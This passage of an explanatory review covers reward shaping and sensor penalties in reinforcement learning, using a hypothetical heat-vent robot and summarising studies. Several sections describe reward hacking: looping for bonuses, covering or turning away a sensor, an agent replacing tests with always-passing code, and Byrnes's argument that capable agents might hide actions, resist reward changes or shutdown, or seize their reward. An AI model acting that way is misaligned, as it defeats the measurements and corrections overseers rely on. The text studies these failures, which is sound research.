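| Ordinary heat penalty, *w* = 0.5 | 0.297 | 0.483 | Long |
| Heat potential, *k* = 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.698 | Short |
| Heat potential, *k* = 50 | 0.772 | 0.698 | Short |

The robot still gets an early warning. On its first surviving pass, the temporal-difference error for entering the hot cell is −0.475, nearly as large as the −0.5 from an ordinary penalty. But the robot then learns that leaving the cell earns a reward that offsets the penalty, so its estimate of the cell's value rises and the deterrent fades. It ends up crossing beside the vent, with a one-in-ten chance of burning, just as it would have without the sensor.

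A heat potential may speed up learning, but it can't make the final policy safer, so a designer who thinks the task reward undervalues the robot has to change the task reward itself. For example, a penalty of 1 for the robot's destruction lowers the short route's value to 0.677 and makes the long route the best. The designer can then add a heat potential of any size to help the robot learn the long route, without working out what a degree of heat is worth.

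The refund can arrive gradually. A robot that stands still in the hot cell receives 0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = +0.025 on every step. If it stayed forever, these rewards would add up to 0.5 in discounted terms, the same amount as the full refund. This is harmless in theory, but it means a heat potential slightly rewards the robot for staying in the heat.

### What happens when the episode ends

As Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, shaping adds a state's potential when the agent reaches it and subtracts it on the next step. The final state has no next step, so its potential must be zero. Otherwise the return includes an extra γⁿΦ(final state), which can differ between policies.

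A designer can easily forget to set the potential to zero at the goal, because the sensor still gives readings there. Suppose the goal is next to a furnace where the heat reading is 1, and *k* = 1.2. If the potential there is left at −1.2, the final step earns 1 + 0.95 × (−1.2) = −0.14, and the robot does best by staying at the start.

Forgetting to zero the potential of a wreck has the opposite effect. A robot destroyed beside the vent receives the penalty for entering but never the bonus that would cancel it. With *k* = 1, this lowers the short route's value by 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.090, to 0.681, and the long route becomes the best. The robot is now safer, but only because the designer has accidentally penalized destruction. The size of that penalty depends on how hot it was where the robot was destroyed, so a robot that fell down a cold stairwell would receive none.

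To speed up learning further, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the rule that final potentials must be zero, and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the best policy.

Under this rule, if all other potentials are negative, moving to any final state, even a disastrous one, raises the potential to zero and so earns a reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that the designer can't fix this by giving good and bad endings different potentials, because the theorem requires those potentials to be equal.

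Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured the damage in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. It saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around it, received a sparse reward for reaching the goal, and learned with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, this potential gave the agent about +0.5 for stepping into lava and about +0.12 for the best step toward the goal. Another potential used the length of the shortest path around the lava.

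The table gives averages over ten runs per condition with the 7 × 7 view. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

| Potential | Early deaths | Success averaged over training | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56% | 76% |
| Straight-line distance | 53.3% | 45% | 61% |
| Straight-line distance, lower beside lava | 56.3% | 47% | 64% |
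| Shortest-path distance | 28.9% | 84% | 93% |

The best policy was the same in all four conditions, apart from a small effect of the time limit, but the straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths. With the 5 × 5 view, both distance potentials more than doubled them. The theorem compares policies by their returns and does not cover how many agents die during learning, which is a serious gap for a designer who trains on real robots.

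The condition closest to a hazard sensor lowered the potential by 0.118 in every cell next to lava. It had no detectable effect on learning, but ten runs are too few to rule out a considerable benefit or harm. It would probably help little because the only way across passes between lava cells, so the potential also discourages the agent from approaching the gap. It also adds 0.118 to the reward for stepping from a neighboring cell into the lava.

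One possible remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. With 1 added, the halfway step into lava would give a reward of −0.5 instead of 0.5. The total reward for every episode that reaches a final state falls by exactly 1, so the ranking of those episodes doesn't change. However, reaching the goal now also brings a penalty, which weakens the signal for success. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this shift only on a similar map with a wall in place of the lava, where three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential and the 5 × 5 view had become stuck in loops. They suspected that small rewards for lingering caused the loops. The shift turned those rewards into penalties, but two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

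### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003) shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for an agent that keeps its value estimates in a table, shaping with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to its starting estimates for every action in state *s* and leaving the reward unchanged.

Suppose a robot has a heat potential of *k* = 0.5 and starting estimates of zero. When it survives entering the hot cell, its error is −0.475 + 0.95 × 0 − 0 = −0.475. A second robot receives no shaping but starts with an estimate of −0.5 for every action in the hot cell. Its error on the same step is 0 + 0.95 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.475. Wiewiora proved by induction that two such robots make identical updates as long as they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under most common selection rules, which depend only on the differences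 between the estimates for a state's actions. The initial offset doesn't change those differences because it is the same for every action in a state.

A hazard potential therefore gives the agent an initial guess that hot places are bad, which it can correct through experience. An ordinary penalty applies on every visit, so further experience reinforces the agent's low estimate of those places.

The equivalence also shows how a potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a goal to find, the time an agent needs may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its estimates start too low. The time grows only polynomially if they start too high and the environment has no randomness, because high estimates encourage a systematic search, as Petrowski and Gašić's constant penalty did. A potential that is negative near hazards and zero elsewhere makes the estimates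 start too low in any task whose rewards are never negative.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. The shaped value of every state is then zero, and the agent only has to learn which actions fall short. A hazard reading should therefore measure how much the danger ahead lowers the true value. Once the vent robot has survived entering the hot cell, it is two steps from the goal and the state's true value is 0.95, higher than at any earlier point on the route. One step earlier, the risk of entering lowers the value from 0.903 to 0.812. An accurate potential would include a reduction of about 0.09 there and none in the hot cell. The thermometer reacts one step too late to be a good potential, and setting *k* = 0.5 makes the potential less accurate.

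Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of estimates should simply use the potential to set the starting values. This is harder with a neural network, so adding the potential to the reward may still be worthwhile.

### How much bad guidance can an agent tolerate?

Edmondson and Petrick (2025), in *Navigating Errors*, tested four algorithms with guidance that was sometimes wrong. Their agents crossed Frozen Lake, an icy grid with holes that end the episode, or pushed a ball through Point Maze. The shaping reward guided agents around the edge of the map instead of along the diagonal, so the experimenters could tell whether an agent was following it. They then reversed the reward's sign at random on up to half the steps and trained each algorithm 15 times at each error rate.

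PPO and table-based Q-learning tolerated error rates of about 30% and broke down near 40%. DQN became unstable above 10%, and soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous movements, became unstable above 20%. Edmondson and Petrick suggest that DQN and soft actor-critic did worse because they store and reuse past rewards, so a single reversed reward misleads the agent many times. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

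The experiment mainly shows how much random noise an agent can average out. When a random share *e* of the shaping rewards has the wrong sign, the average shaping reward is (1 − *e*)F − *e*F = (1 − 2*e*)F. At an error rate of 30%, the average still has the right sign, at 40% of its original strength. The results are less reassuring about a miscalibrated sensor, because it is wrong in the same way every time and averaging can't correct its errors.

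The straight-line potential in the lava task is a better example of consistent error, because it pulls the agent toward the lava wherever the gap isn't on the direct line. Three of its ten runs with the larger view never learned the task, compared with one of ten without shaping and none with the shortest-path potential. That difference could be due to chance. The advantage of the shortest-path potential over the straight-line one is much clearer and appeared with both views.

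The Point Maze results also show that a shaping reward can mislead an agent if it only resembles a potential. Edmondson and Petrick gave a fixed value to everything outside the desired route and treated standing still as a special case, so penalties and bonuses didn't cancel. Soft actor-critic kept to the longer edge route after training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave their agent a bonus for each step closer to the goal but removed the penalty for retreating. None of its 20 runs learned either task, because the agent went in circles collecting the bonus, much as a simulated bicycle had done in a well-known early experiment.

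### Smaller gains on a humanoid robot

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used small grids. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tried it on a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed using ten leg joints. They wanted it to stay upright, keep its body at a height of 0.6 m and hold its legs symmetrically. They rewarded these things directly in one condition and used the same three terms as potentials in another.

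The potentials sped up learning only slightly. Their main advantage was being easier to tune. When the experimenters varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the direct rewards often made the robot run worse, because it gave up speed to improve its posture. The potentials affected its running much less. The robot's average height was 0.596 m with the direct reward, close to the target, and 0.639 m with the potential. The potential had guided the robot without holding it to a height that didn't suit its running.

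This freedom is welcome for a posture preference, but if the term had been a safety margin, the same result would mean that the robot had drifted outside that margin.

Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the exact formula, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping term while keeping 0.99 elsewhere. The result is no longer strictly potential-based, because

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

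The bracketed term is the exact form, and the remaining term, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), is an ordinary reward. With γ = 0.99, the robot therefore still received a direct reward for posture equal to one hundredth of the potential. That is probably too small to matter here, but with a large enough weight it could change the best policy.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer who doesn't know a good potential in advance may want to learn one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's (2012) extension of the theorem to potentials that change over time. The shaping rewards still cancel as long as the program uses the same potential value when the agent enters a state and when it next leaves. By the same reasoning, a noisy thermometer does no lasting harm if the program stores each reading and uses it for both calculations.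 According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), it is unresolved how the speed at which a shaping signal changes relates to the learner's stability.

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) used the agent's current value estimates, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. They proved that learning converges when η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor. They used γ = 0.99, which makes the upper limit about 0.005. In their tests on 40 Atari games, η ranged from 0.5 to 10, roughly 100 times that limit or more, so the proof does not cover those tests.

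Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 of the games and fell in six. These figures are biased upward because the experimenters picked the best of six values of η for each game after seeing the results. The experimenters also showed that, for a simple learning rule, this kind of shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by the same number. Part of the gain may therefore come from faster updates, since all the agents used the same basic learning rate. The method also adds no new information. A robot whose estimates are all zero has a potential of zero everywhere, so it can't learn about a vent this way until it has found some reward.

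In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) let the potential depend on the agent's whole history. They model learning as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose states include that history as well as the agent's surroundings. Part of a state's value comes from what the agent has learned, and the other part is what its current situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. Lidayan and colleagues interpret a penalty for straining a joint as a correction to this second part, for agents that start out too optimistic about risky situations.

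They proved that a potential over histories never changes which learning algorithm is best. For an ordinary agent learning a single task, they proved a slightly weaker result. If the potential has an upper limit and never decreases during training, the policy that is best under the shaped reward eventually comes as close as desired to the true best. This happens because a potential that only rises and can't pass a limit must eventually almost stop rising, which leaves almost no extra reward to collect.

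They tested this on Mountain Car, in which a car has to back up one slope to gain the speed to climb the other. With a direct reward for distance from the valley floor, the car learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed the problem but didn't help the car learn, possibly because the car was penalized each time it rolled back down. A potential based on the greatest distance so far (smoothed over time) didn't penalize rolling back, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

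A designer could treat hazards similarly by using the number of distinct hot places the robot has found as the potential. The robot would then earn a reward only the first time it found each place. But this would also encourage it to look for heat, so the method would suit a simulator better than a real building.

### Combining a penalty with a potential

A potential can't make the final policy safer but an ordinary penalty can, so some designers use both. In *AtlasVA*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which processes images and text, on box-pushing puzzles, icy grids, indoor navigation and robotic manipulation. Their program keeps a danger map of places where failed attempts ended and an affinity map of places that successful attempts passed through. Both maps start from simple rules about the layout, such as that a box pushed into a corner is stuck.

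At each step, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the danger value of the place it enters, which is not returned when the agent leaves. It also receives a reward equal to the change in affinity between its old place and its new one. Wang and colleagues write that the danger penalty "intentionally alters the optimal policy" so that the agent avoids hazardous shortcuts. The affinity term is a difference of potentials without the discount, so it has the same small remainder as the humanoid's shaping. Using an ordinary penalty for danger is sensible because it is meant to change the agent's priorities, and it is also sensible that the affinity term mostly cancels out, since it is only meant to guide the agent.

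The trained agent succeeded in 93% of tasks on average, compared with 78% for the strongest earlier method built on an open model. In the main comparison, performance fell when Wang and colleagues removed the penalty and the affinity term together, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty contributed anything. Success rates also don't show whether the agent took fewer risks.

A weakness of the danger map is that it records the share of failed attempts that ended in each place, not the share of all attempts. If only one attempt in a batch of 128 fails, the place where it ended gets a danger value of 1 for that batch, the same as if all 128 had failed there. Averaging over batches reduces this effect, but the penalty still doesn't shrink as failures become rare.

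### Should the best policy stay the same?

The theorem assumes that the designer's reward is also the right one to give the agent. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) argued against this assumption in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They separate the score by which a designer judges an agent from the reward the agent learns from, and ask which reward leads to the highest score. The score itself is a good enough reward for an agent with unlimited time and computing power, but a limited agent may score higher with a different one. According to Lidayan and colleagues, an earlier version of the argument concluded that the best reward depends on the agent's properties and on what its likely environments have in common.

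In the vent robot example, suppose the designer counts each destroyed robot as a loss of 5 and includes this in the reward. The short route is then worth 0.297 and the long route 0.698. The robot tries each route five times and afterward sticks to the one with the better average. There is a 59% chance that no robot burns in five passes along the short route, in which case that route appears to be worth 0.857 and the robot settles on it. Otherwise, it settles on the long route. Averaged over both possibilities, the learned policy is worth about 0.46.

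Adding an ordinary heat penalty of *w* = 0.5 solves the problem. Even if no robot burns, the short route averages 0.857 − 0.475 = 0.382 and the long route 0.483, so the robot always chooses the long route and the designer's score is 0.698. A heat potential would not have helped, because the amounts it subtracts and adds back cancel within each trip, leaving the averages unchanged. Here, the robot does better by the designer's score when it learns from a reward that differs from that score.

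Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the shaping rewards cancel along every path, whatever the agent can see, so a narrow field of view doesn't by itself change the ranking of policies. The vent robot goes wrong because it stops learning before it has enough evidence about a rare harm. With several hundred trips instead of five, it would almost certainly find the right route from the designer's reward alone, but the designer would lose dozens of robots.

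The ordinary penalty helped because the designer already knew that heat was dangerous and roughly how dangerous. If the heat had come from a sunlit floor, the same penalty would have made the robot take the long route permanently, whereas with a potential-based penalty it would still have chosen the short one.

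## How does a penalty make an agent pursue the wrong thing?

A designer who penalizes a sensor reading wants the agent to avoid danger. But the agent will learn whatever behavior earns the most reward, which may be getting itself destroyed quickly or covering the sensor. AI researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

### Going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. It collected rewards on the half of each circle that led toward the goal, with no penalty for the half that led away.

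Klassen illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move, a step forward and a step back earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so an agent that keeps moving back and forth eventually collects more than the goal's reward. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every backward move, the two steps earn −2, the same as two moves in the original task.

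Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the loop in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, using a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The agent received a bonus of 1 for each move right or down. With a discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left indefinitely earns about 50 in discounted bonuses, while the direct 38-step route earns about 32. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as it practiced.

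They then converted the same bonus into a potential that changed during training. This potential, Φ, was a second set of value estimates that learned to predict the future bonuses with their sign reversed. The agent learned much faster than one with no bonus, but the method's guarantee has a gap. Shaping lowers the value of each action by that action's Φ, and the proof corrects only for Φ's starting value, which is zero. Once Φ has been learned, subtracting it adds the predicted bonuses. With enough training, an agent that didn't correct for the current Φ would therefore rank its actions as if it had received the plain bonus.

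A heat sensor can create the same kind of loop. Suppose the vent robot earns 0.5 times any fall in its heat reading but loses nothing when the reading rises. It can step into the hot cell, step back out for a bonus of 0.5, and repeat. Starting from the cell just before the hot one, this is worth

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95²) = 2.28

even with a one-in-ten chance of destruction on every entry. Continuing to the goal is worth only 1.24, including one bonus for leaving the heat. The robot does best by going in and out until it burns, which takes ten entries on average. A matching charge for entering would remove the profit, as in potential-based shaping.

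A plain sensor penalty can't make a loop profitable, because it only takes reward away. The risk comes from bonuses, including those meant to offset the timidity that penalties cause. Xiong and Chen (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small simulated car to back and turn its way out of dead ends. It earned 500 for escaping and lost 100 for a collision or 500 for a crash. To discourage the car from freezing, they also gave it a reward at every step of

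|v| + |ω| + v cos θ

where v is its speed, ω is its turning rate, and θ is the angle to the goal.

By this formula, a car that rocks back and forth at full speed with its wheels fully turned earns about 4.6 per step. Over a 500-step episode, that adds up to about 455 after discounting, compared with about 426 for driving straight to an exit 3 meters away. Even so, an agent may never find such a loop. The trained car evidently hadn't settled on rocking, because it escaped from more dead ends than the conventional planners it was compared with.

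Loops also occur on real hardware. *Problem and Setup* reports that a camera-guided robot first learned to drive in tight circles, which was correct given the reward. Its builder added a penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight.

### Ending the episode early

A penalty that the agent can't avoid may teach it to end the episode early. Suppose an agent loses 0.05 on every step, wherever it goes, and the discount factor is 0.95. If it never finds the goal, its discounted losses add up to 0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1.0. If it destroys itself on the first step, it loses only 0.05.

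An agent that already knows an 8-step route to a goal worth 1 has no such incentive. The goal is worth 0.698 after discounting and the penalties along the way total 0.337, so the agent still gains about 0.36. Any known route of up to 15 steps is better than immediate destruction. The failure therefore depends on the task reward being sparse. A new agent may receive hundreds of penalties before its first success, and until then quick destruction is the best result it has experienced. The fear signal that never switched off in Sanchez and colleagues' experiment had this problem, and it shortened episodes.

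One remedy is to add a penalty for being destroyed. In this example, a destruction penalty above 0.95 makes immediate destruction worse than wandering forever. The penalty needed rises steeply with the discount factor: at a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for wandering forever adds up to 5, so the destruction penalty would have to exceed 4.95.

Another remedy is to keep the episode going. In *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards*, Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to cross a field of rotating sprinklers without getting wet. The agent earned 25 for reaching its target, lost 2 for hitting the spray or leaving the map, and lost 0.25 for entering a safety margin around the spray. Leaving the map ended the episode only later in training. Iceland and colleagues say they let the episode continue early on to avoid "degenerate policies".

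The reward sizes suggest why the rule might help. If the margin penalty applies at every step, eight steps inside the margin add up to the same penalty as leaving the map, so an agent caught among the sprinklers could lose less by leaving. But Iceland and colleagues don't describe the degenerate policies or report training without the rule, so its effect is unknown. They also tried a penalty of 0.01 per step, which produced no measurable improvement. With their discount factor of 0.995, that penalty can never total more than 2, so by itself it gave the agent no reason to leave the map.

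### Lowering the reading instead of the danger

A robot can lower its heat reading by moving away from the heat, or by covering the thermometer, turning it away or breaking it. Suppose the vent robot can cover its thermometer in one step at the start of each trip. It can then take the short route without any penalty and reach the goal on the fifth step, which is worth 0.9 × 0.95⁴ = 0.733. With the thermometer uncovered and a penalty weight of 0.5, its best choice is the long route, worth 0.483. The robot therefore covers the thermometer and walks past the vent. This is worse than having no penalty, because the robot takes the same risk and arrives one step later.

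Changing the weight doesn't help, because the short route is best for the robot at any weight. Below about 0.04, the robot does best with the thermometer uncovered, and above that, it does best by covering it. A penalty for the harm itself works better. If the robot also loses 1 when it is destroyed, then with the thermometer covered, the short route's value falls to 0.643, while the long route is worth 0.663. The robot still covers its thermometer, but it stays away from the vent.

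This example is hypothetical, as is one from Byrnes (2025), *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, in which an AI system rewarded for a user's daily steps straps the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike and colleagues, includes an artificial version in which an agent is rewarded for tomato plants that look watered and can put a bucket on its head that makes them all look that way. Byrnes also mentions a coding task studied at DeepMind, where an agent rewarded for passing tests can replace them with code that always reports success. The tests serve as the sensor in that task, although nothing physical is at risk.

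Turning the sensor away is probably the easiest form of tampering for a robot to learn, because it may need no special action. A robot whose only range finder faces forward can reduce its penalty by backing toward a wall. Rehberg and Alexis's added reward for flying toward observed space discourages this sort of behavior.

A designer who trains in simulation can avoid the problem by calculating the penalty from the simulator's exact geometry, as Hao did. Covering a simulated sensor then doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. But if the robot keeps learning after deployment, the penalty has to come from a real sensor, and the agent can again reduce it by tampering with that sensor.

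### Faulty and missing readings

A sensor can also give a wrong reading, or none, without any tampering. The designer has to decide what reward to give when a reading is missing. Xiong and Chen set it to zero whenever data from the car's laser range finder were missing, so that sensor glitches would not corrupt learning.

Whether a reward of zero for a missing sensor reading is neutral depends on the rest of the reward. In Xiong and Chen's formula, the movement terms can't add up to less than zero, so a moving car usually earns a positive reward and a glitch slightly lowers it. But if the car hit a wall during a glitch, the rule as they describe it would give 0 instead of −100. With a plain sensor penalty, zero is the best reward available on any step without a goal, so giving zero for missing readings would reward the agent for whatever made the sensor fail.

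The agent also still learns from a step with zero reward. Suppose the car expects to earn 2 per step indefinitely, which gives a value of 200 at a discount factor of 0.99. On a step with missing data, its temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.99 × 200 − 200 = −2, so it lowers its value estimate for the state it was in. To keep the missing data from affecting what the car learns, the program would have to skip the update but still record any collision that another sensor detected.

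Sensor failures do more harm when the hazard causes them. Suppose the vent robot has a penalty weight of 0.5 and its program treats missing readings as zero heat. If readings go missing at random everywhere, the long route remains best until about 72% are lost. If they go missing only beside the vent, perhaps because heat disrupts the thermometer, the short route becomes best once about 39% are lost there.

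The designer could instead treat a missing reading as maximum danger, which removes any benefit from breaking the sensor. But if the sensor failed permanently, the robot would receive a penalty on every step and could again do best by ending the episode.

### Shaping hidden inside the reward

These failures are easier to catch when the designer keeps the task reward separate from anything added to help the agent learn. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox argues that researchers seldom do this. Knox calls a reward function aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as the people affected would.

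A penalty can rank outcomes correctly and still lead an agent to take unacceptable risks. Suppose a self-driving car receives a reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the car should set off, even though few passengers would accept that risk. It would set off whenever the chance of a crash was below one in six.

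Knox and four colleagues examined published reward functions for autonomous driving. Nine were described in enough detail to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. In Knox's simplified illustration, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 when it crashes. The penalty correctly lowers the return for crashing, but the progress rewards outweigh it, so the car ends with 3 while the parked car has 0.

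Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 used reward shaping, including rewards for keeping away from other vehicles. They obtained full details for eight of these. None of the eight separated its shaping from its true reward or used a recognized method of safe shaping, and only one acknowledged that shaping could have adverse effects. Readers of these papers can't tell whether a penalty for closeness reflects a real preference for wide margins or is only meant to speed up learning.

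Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. If they still want shaping, they should add it as a separate function and plot the return with and without it during training. If they plotted only the shaped return, the robot that earned a bonus for leaving the heat would appear to be succeeding, because that return would rise as the robot learned to go in and out of the hot cell, even though its task return stayed at zero.

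A reward based only on outcomes may be too sparse to learn from, which is partly why Xiong and Chen added movement bonuses. Iceland and colleagues' results show that the balance between rewarding outcomes and rewarding progress matters. When they cut the reward for reaching the target from 25 to 5 and raised the reward for progress from 0.005 to 0.1, the agent's paths shortened from 135 steps to 127, but its success rate fell from 85% to 75%. Singh and colleagues argue that a limited agent may do better with a reward other than the designer's score, which also counts against a blanket rule of rewarding only outcomes.

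Knox accepts some forms of shaping, including potential-based shaping and fading out the added reward during training, but notes that users of potential-based shaping often overlook its assumptions. Fading suits a penalty that is only a training aid, but not one that represents a real cost, such as the price of a robot.

Designers usually find a reward function by trial and error. In Knox's survey of 24 reinforcement-learning experts, 92% had designed their most recent one this way. Knox also found that the best reward function for one learning setup can be inferior in another. A penalty tuned until one algorithm behaves well may therefore fail with another, even though the hazard is the same.

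### Can feedback correct a bad signal?

A larger dispute is whether measured signals can safely guide much more capable agents. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that future AI agents learn mainly from their own experience, with "grounded" rewards that measure the effects of their actions. Possible signals include pleasure and pain, health measurements, profit and energy consumption. They contrast these with rewards from human experts who judge an action before seeing its consequences. An agent that learns from such experts can't discover strategies the experts fail to appreciate.

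Silver and Sutton accept that maximizing a single signal would not give users enough control. They suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent would learn from these measured signals, while feedback on the user's satisfaction would adjust which ones the network used. They argue that people could often correct a misaligned reward gradually in this way. For instance, they could stop an agent told to make paperclips from using up the Earth's resources, although there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

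In the vent robot example, suppose the heat penalty starts with a weight of zero and the owner's annoyance at each destroyed robot raises it by 0.05. The long route becomes the best once the weight passes about 0.14, so the third loss changes the robot's behavior. At one loss in ten trips, this takes about 30 trips on average. The owner doesn't need to know the right weight in advance, but loses three robots before the behavior changes.

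Byrnes, who works on aligning this kind of agent, agrees that powerful AI may well come from reinforcement learning but thinks the plan for controlling it would fail. An agent could get a better fitness score by forcing its user to exercise, and better feedback by forcing the user to rate it well. Byrnes argues that adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous.

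The robot that can cover its thermometer illustrates Byrnes's point on a small scale. Each loss raises the penalty weight, but the robot goes past the vent at every weight, so feedback that only changes the weight can't fix the problem. The owner would have to add something new, such as a penalty for destruction. Silver and Sutton could reply that their network would have many signals to use, including signs of the owner's distress. Silver made a similar argument on a podcast that Byrnes quotes, though he said that much more research was needed. Byrnes answers that signs of distress are also measurements, so an agent could reduce them without reducing the distress.

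Both sides accept that trial and error can fix many bad rewards, and Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while. They disagree about what happens once an agent can predict that people will change its reward or switch it off. It may then hide what it is doing or try to stop them. Byrnes also points out that an agent chooses plans using its learned value estimates, and the reward corrects those estimates only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to change the reward function. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a 2026 blog post, raises the simpler concern that misleading feedback could make an adaptable reward worse.

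A commenter on Byrnes's article suggested that the problem might be self-limiting, because an agent that games its reward won't do useful work, so developers would have to solve specification gaming to make agents highly capable. Byrnes replied that people could withhold reward until they were sure a project had succeeded. This could make an agent profitable without making it safe, since a sufficiently capable agent could eventually seize control of the reward. The commenter agreed that this could happen if security failed, but thought people could check an agent's work more easily than Byrnes supposed.

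Sutton responded to Byrnes on X. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton later attributed public fear of AI partly to politics and recommended "decentralized cooperation". His view concerns how people and AI should live together and doesn't explain how to write a reward that an agent can't game.

Neither Silver and Sutton nor Byrnes tested the proposed system, and experiments with small robots couldn't settle Byrnes's predictions about very capable agents. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists but says nobody yet has a convincing plan for one. Silver and Sutton's approach is reasonable for a robot that can't reach its own thermometer or influence its owner, provided the owner can tolerate the losses that occur while the reward is being corrected.

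## How large should the penalty be, and does a limit work better?

A heat penalty can be too small to keep the vent robot away from the vent, or so large that the robot never sets out. The short route's single heat reading of 1 comes on the second step, so with penalty weight *w* that route is worth 0.772 − 0.95*w*. The long route's five readings of 0.1 add up to 0.430 after discounting, so that route is worth 0.698 − 0.430*w*. Staying at the start is worth 0 at any weight.

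### Too small, useful and too large

| Penalty weight | Short route | Long route | Staying at the start | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.677 | 0.655 | 0 | Short route |
| 0.5 | 0.297 | 0.483 | 0 | Long route |
| 1.5 | −0.653 | 0.054 | 0 | Long route |
| 2 | −1.128 | −0.161 | 0 | Staying |

With no penalty, the short route is worth 0.073 more than the long route, but it loses 0.520 more for each unit of weight. The two are therefore equal at a weight of 0.073/0.520, or about 0.14. The long route stops being worth taking when 0.430*w* reaches 0.698, at a weight of about 1.62. A designer who wants the robot to take the long route has to choose a weight between those two values.

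That range is wide, with an upper end more than eleven times its lower end, but it depends on the value of the goal and on how warm the safe route is.

| Situation | Detour begins above | Robot stays at the start above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.14 | 1.62 |
| Goal worth 10 | 1.41 | 16.2 |
| Goal worth 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.16 |
| Long route reads 0 | 0.08 | Never |
| Long route reads 0.05 | 0.10 | 3.25 |
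| Long route reads 0.15 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| Long route reads 0.2 | 0.811 | 0.812 |

Both ends of the range scale in proportion to the goal's reward. A weight of 0.5 produces the detour when that reward is between about 0.31 and 3.5. If a designer raises the reward to 10 and leaves the penalty weight unchanged, the robot will go past the vent again.

Background warmth is a bigger problem because it raises the smallest penalty weight that works and lowers the largest. Once the sensor reads slightly more than 0.2 on the long route, no weight works, because any penalty large enough to keep the robot away from the vent also keeps it at the start. The designer then needs a better sensor or a penalty function that ignores weak readings.

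Basing the weight on the robot's real value doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose the robot is worth 20 goals and each pass beside the vent has a 10% chance of destroying it. A weight of 2 then penalizes the vent correctly, but it also subtracts 0.2 for each warm step of the long route, as if that step had a 1% chance of destroying the robot. The robot stays at the start, although the long route is perfectly safe. A penalty of 20 only for destruction would leave the long route's value at 0.698, and the robot would take it.

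### The same weights in six tasks

Larger experiments show how much the right penalty weight varies between tasks. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a benchmark of six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only first-person images. In one task it gathers items among pools of lava, and in another it descends a cave where long falls hurt it. The game records the harm in each episode, such as health lost or bystanders killed, separately from the reward. Because this record comes from the game itself, the experiments avoid the errors of a physical sensor.

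They trained agents with PPO on the task reward minus a weighted cost, using a weight of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2. The table gives the reward and then the cost per episode on the easiest level.

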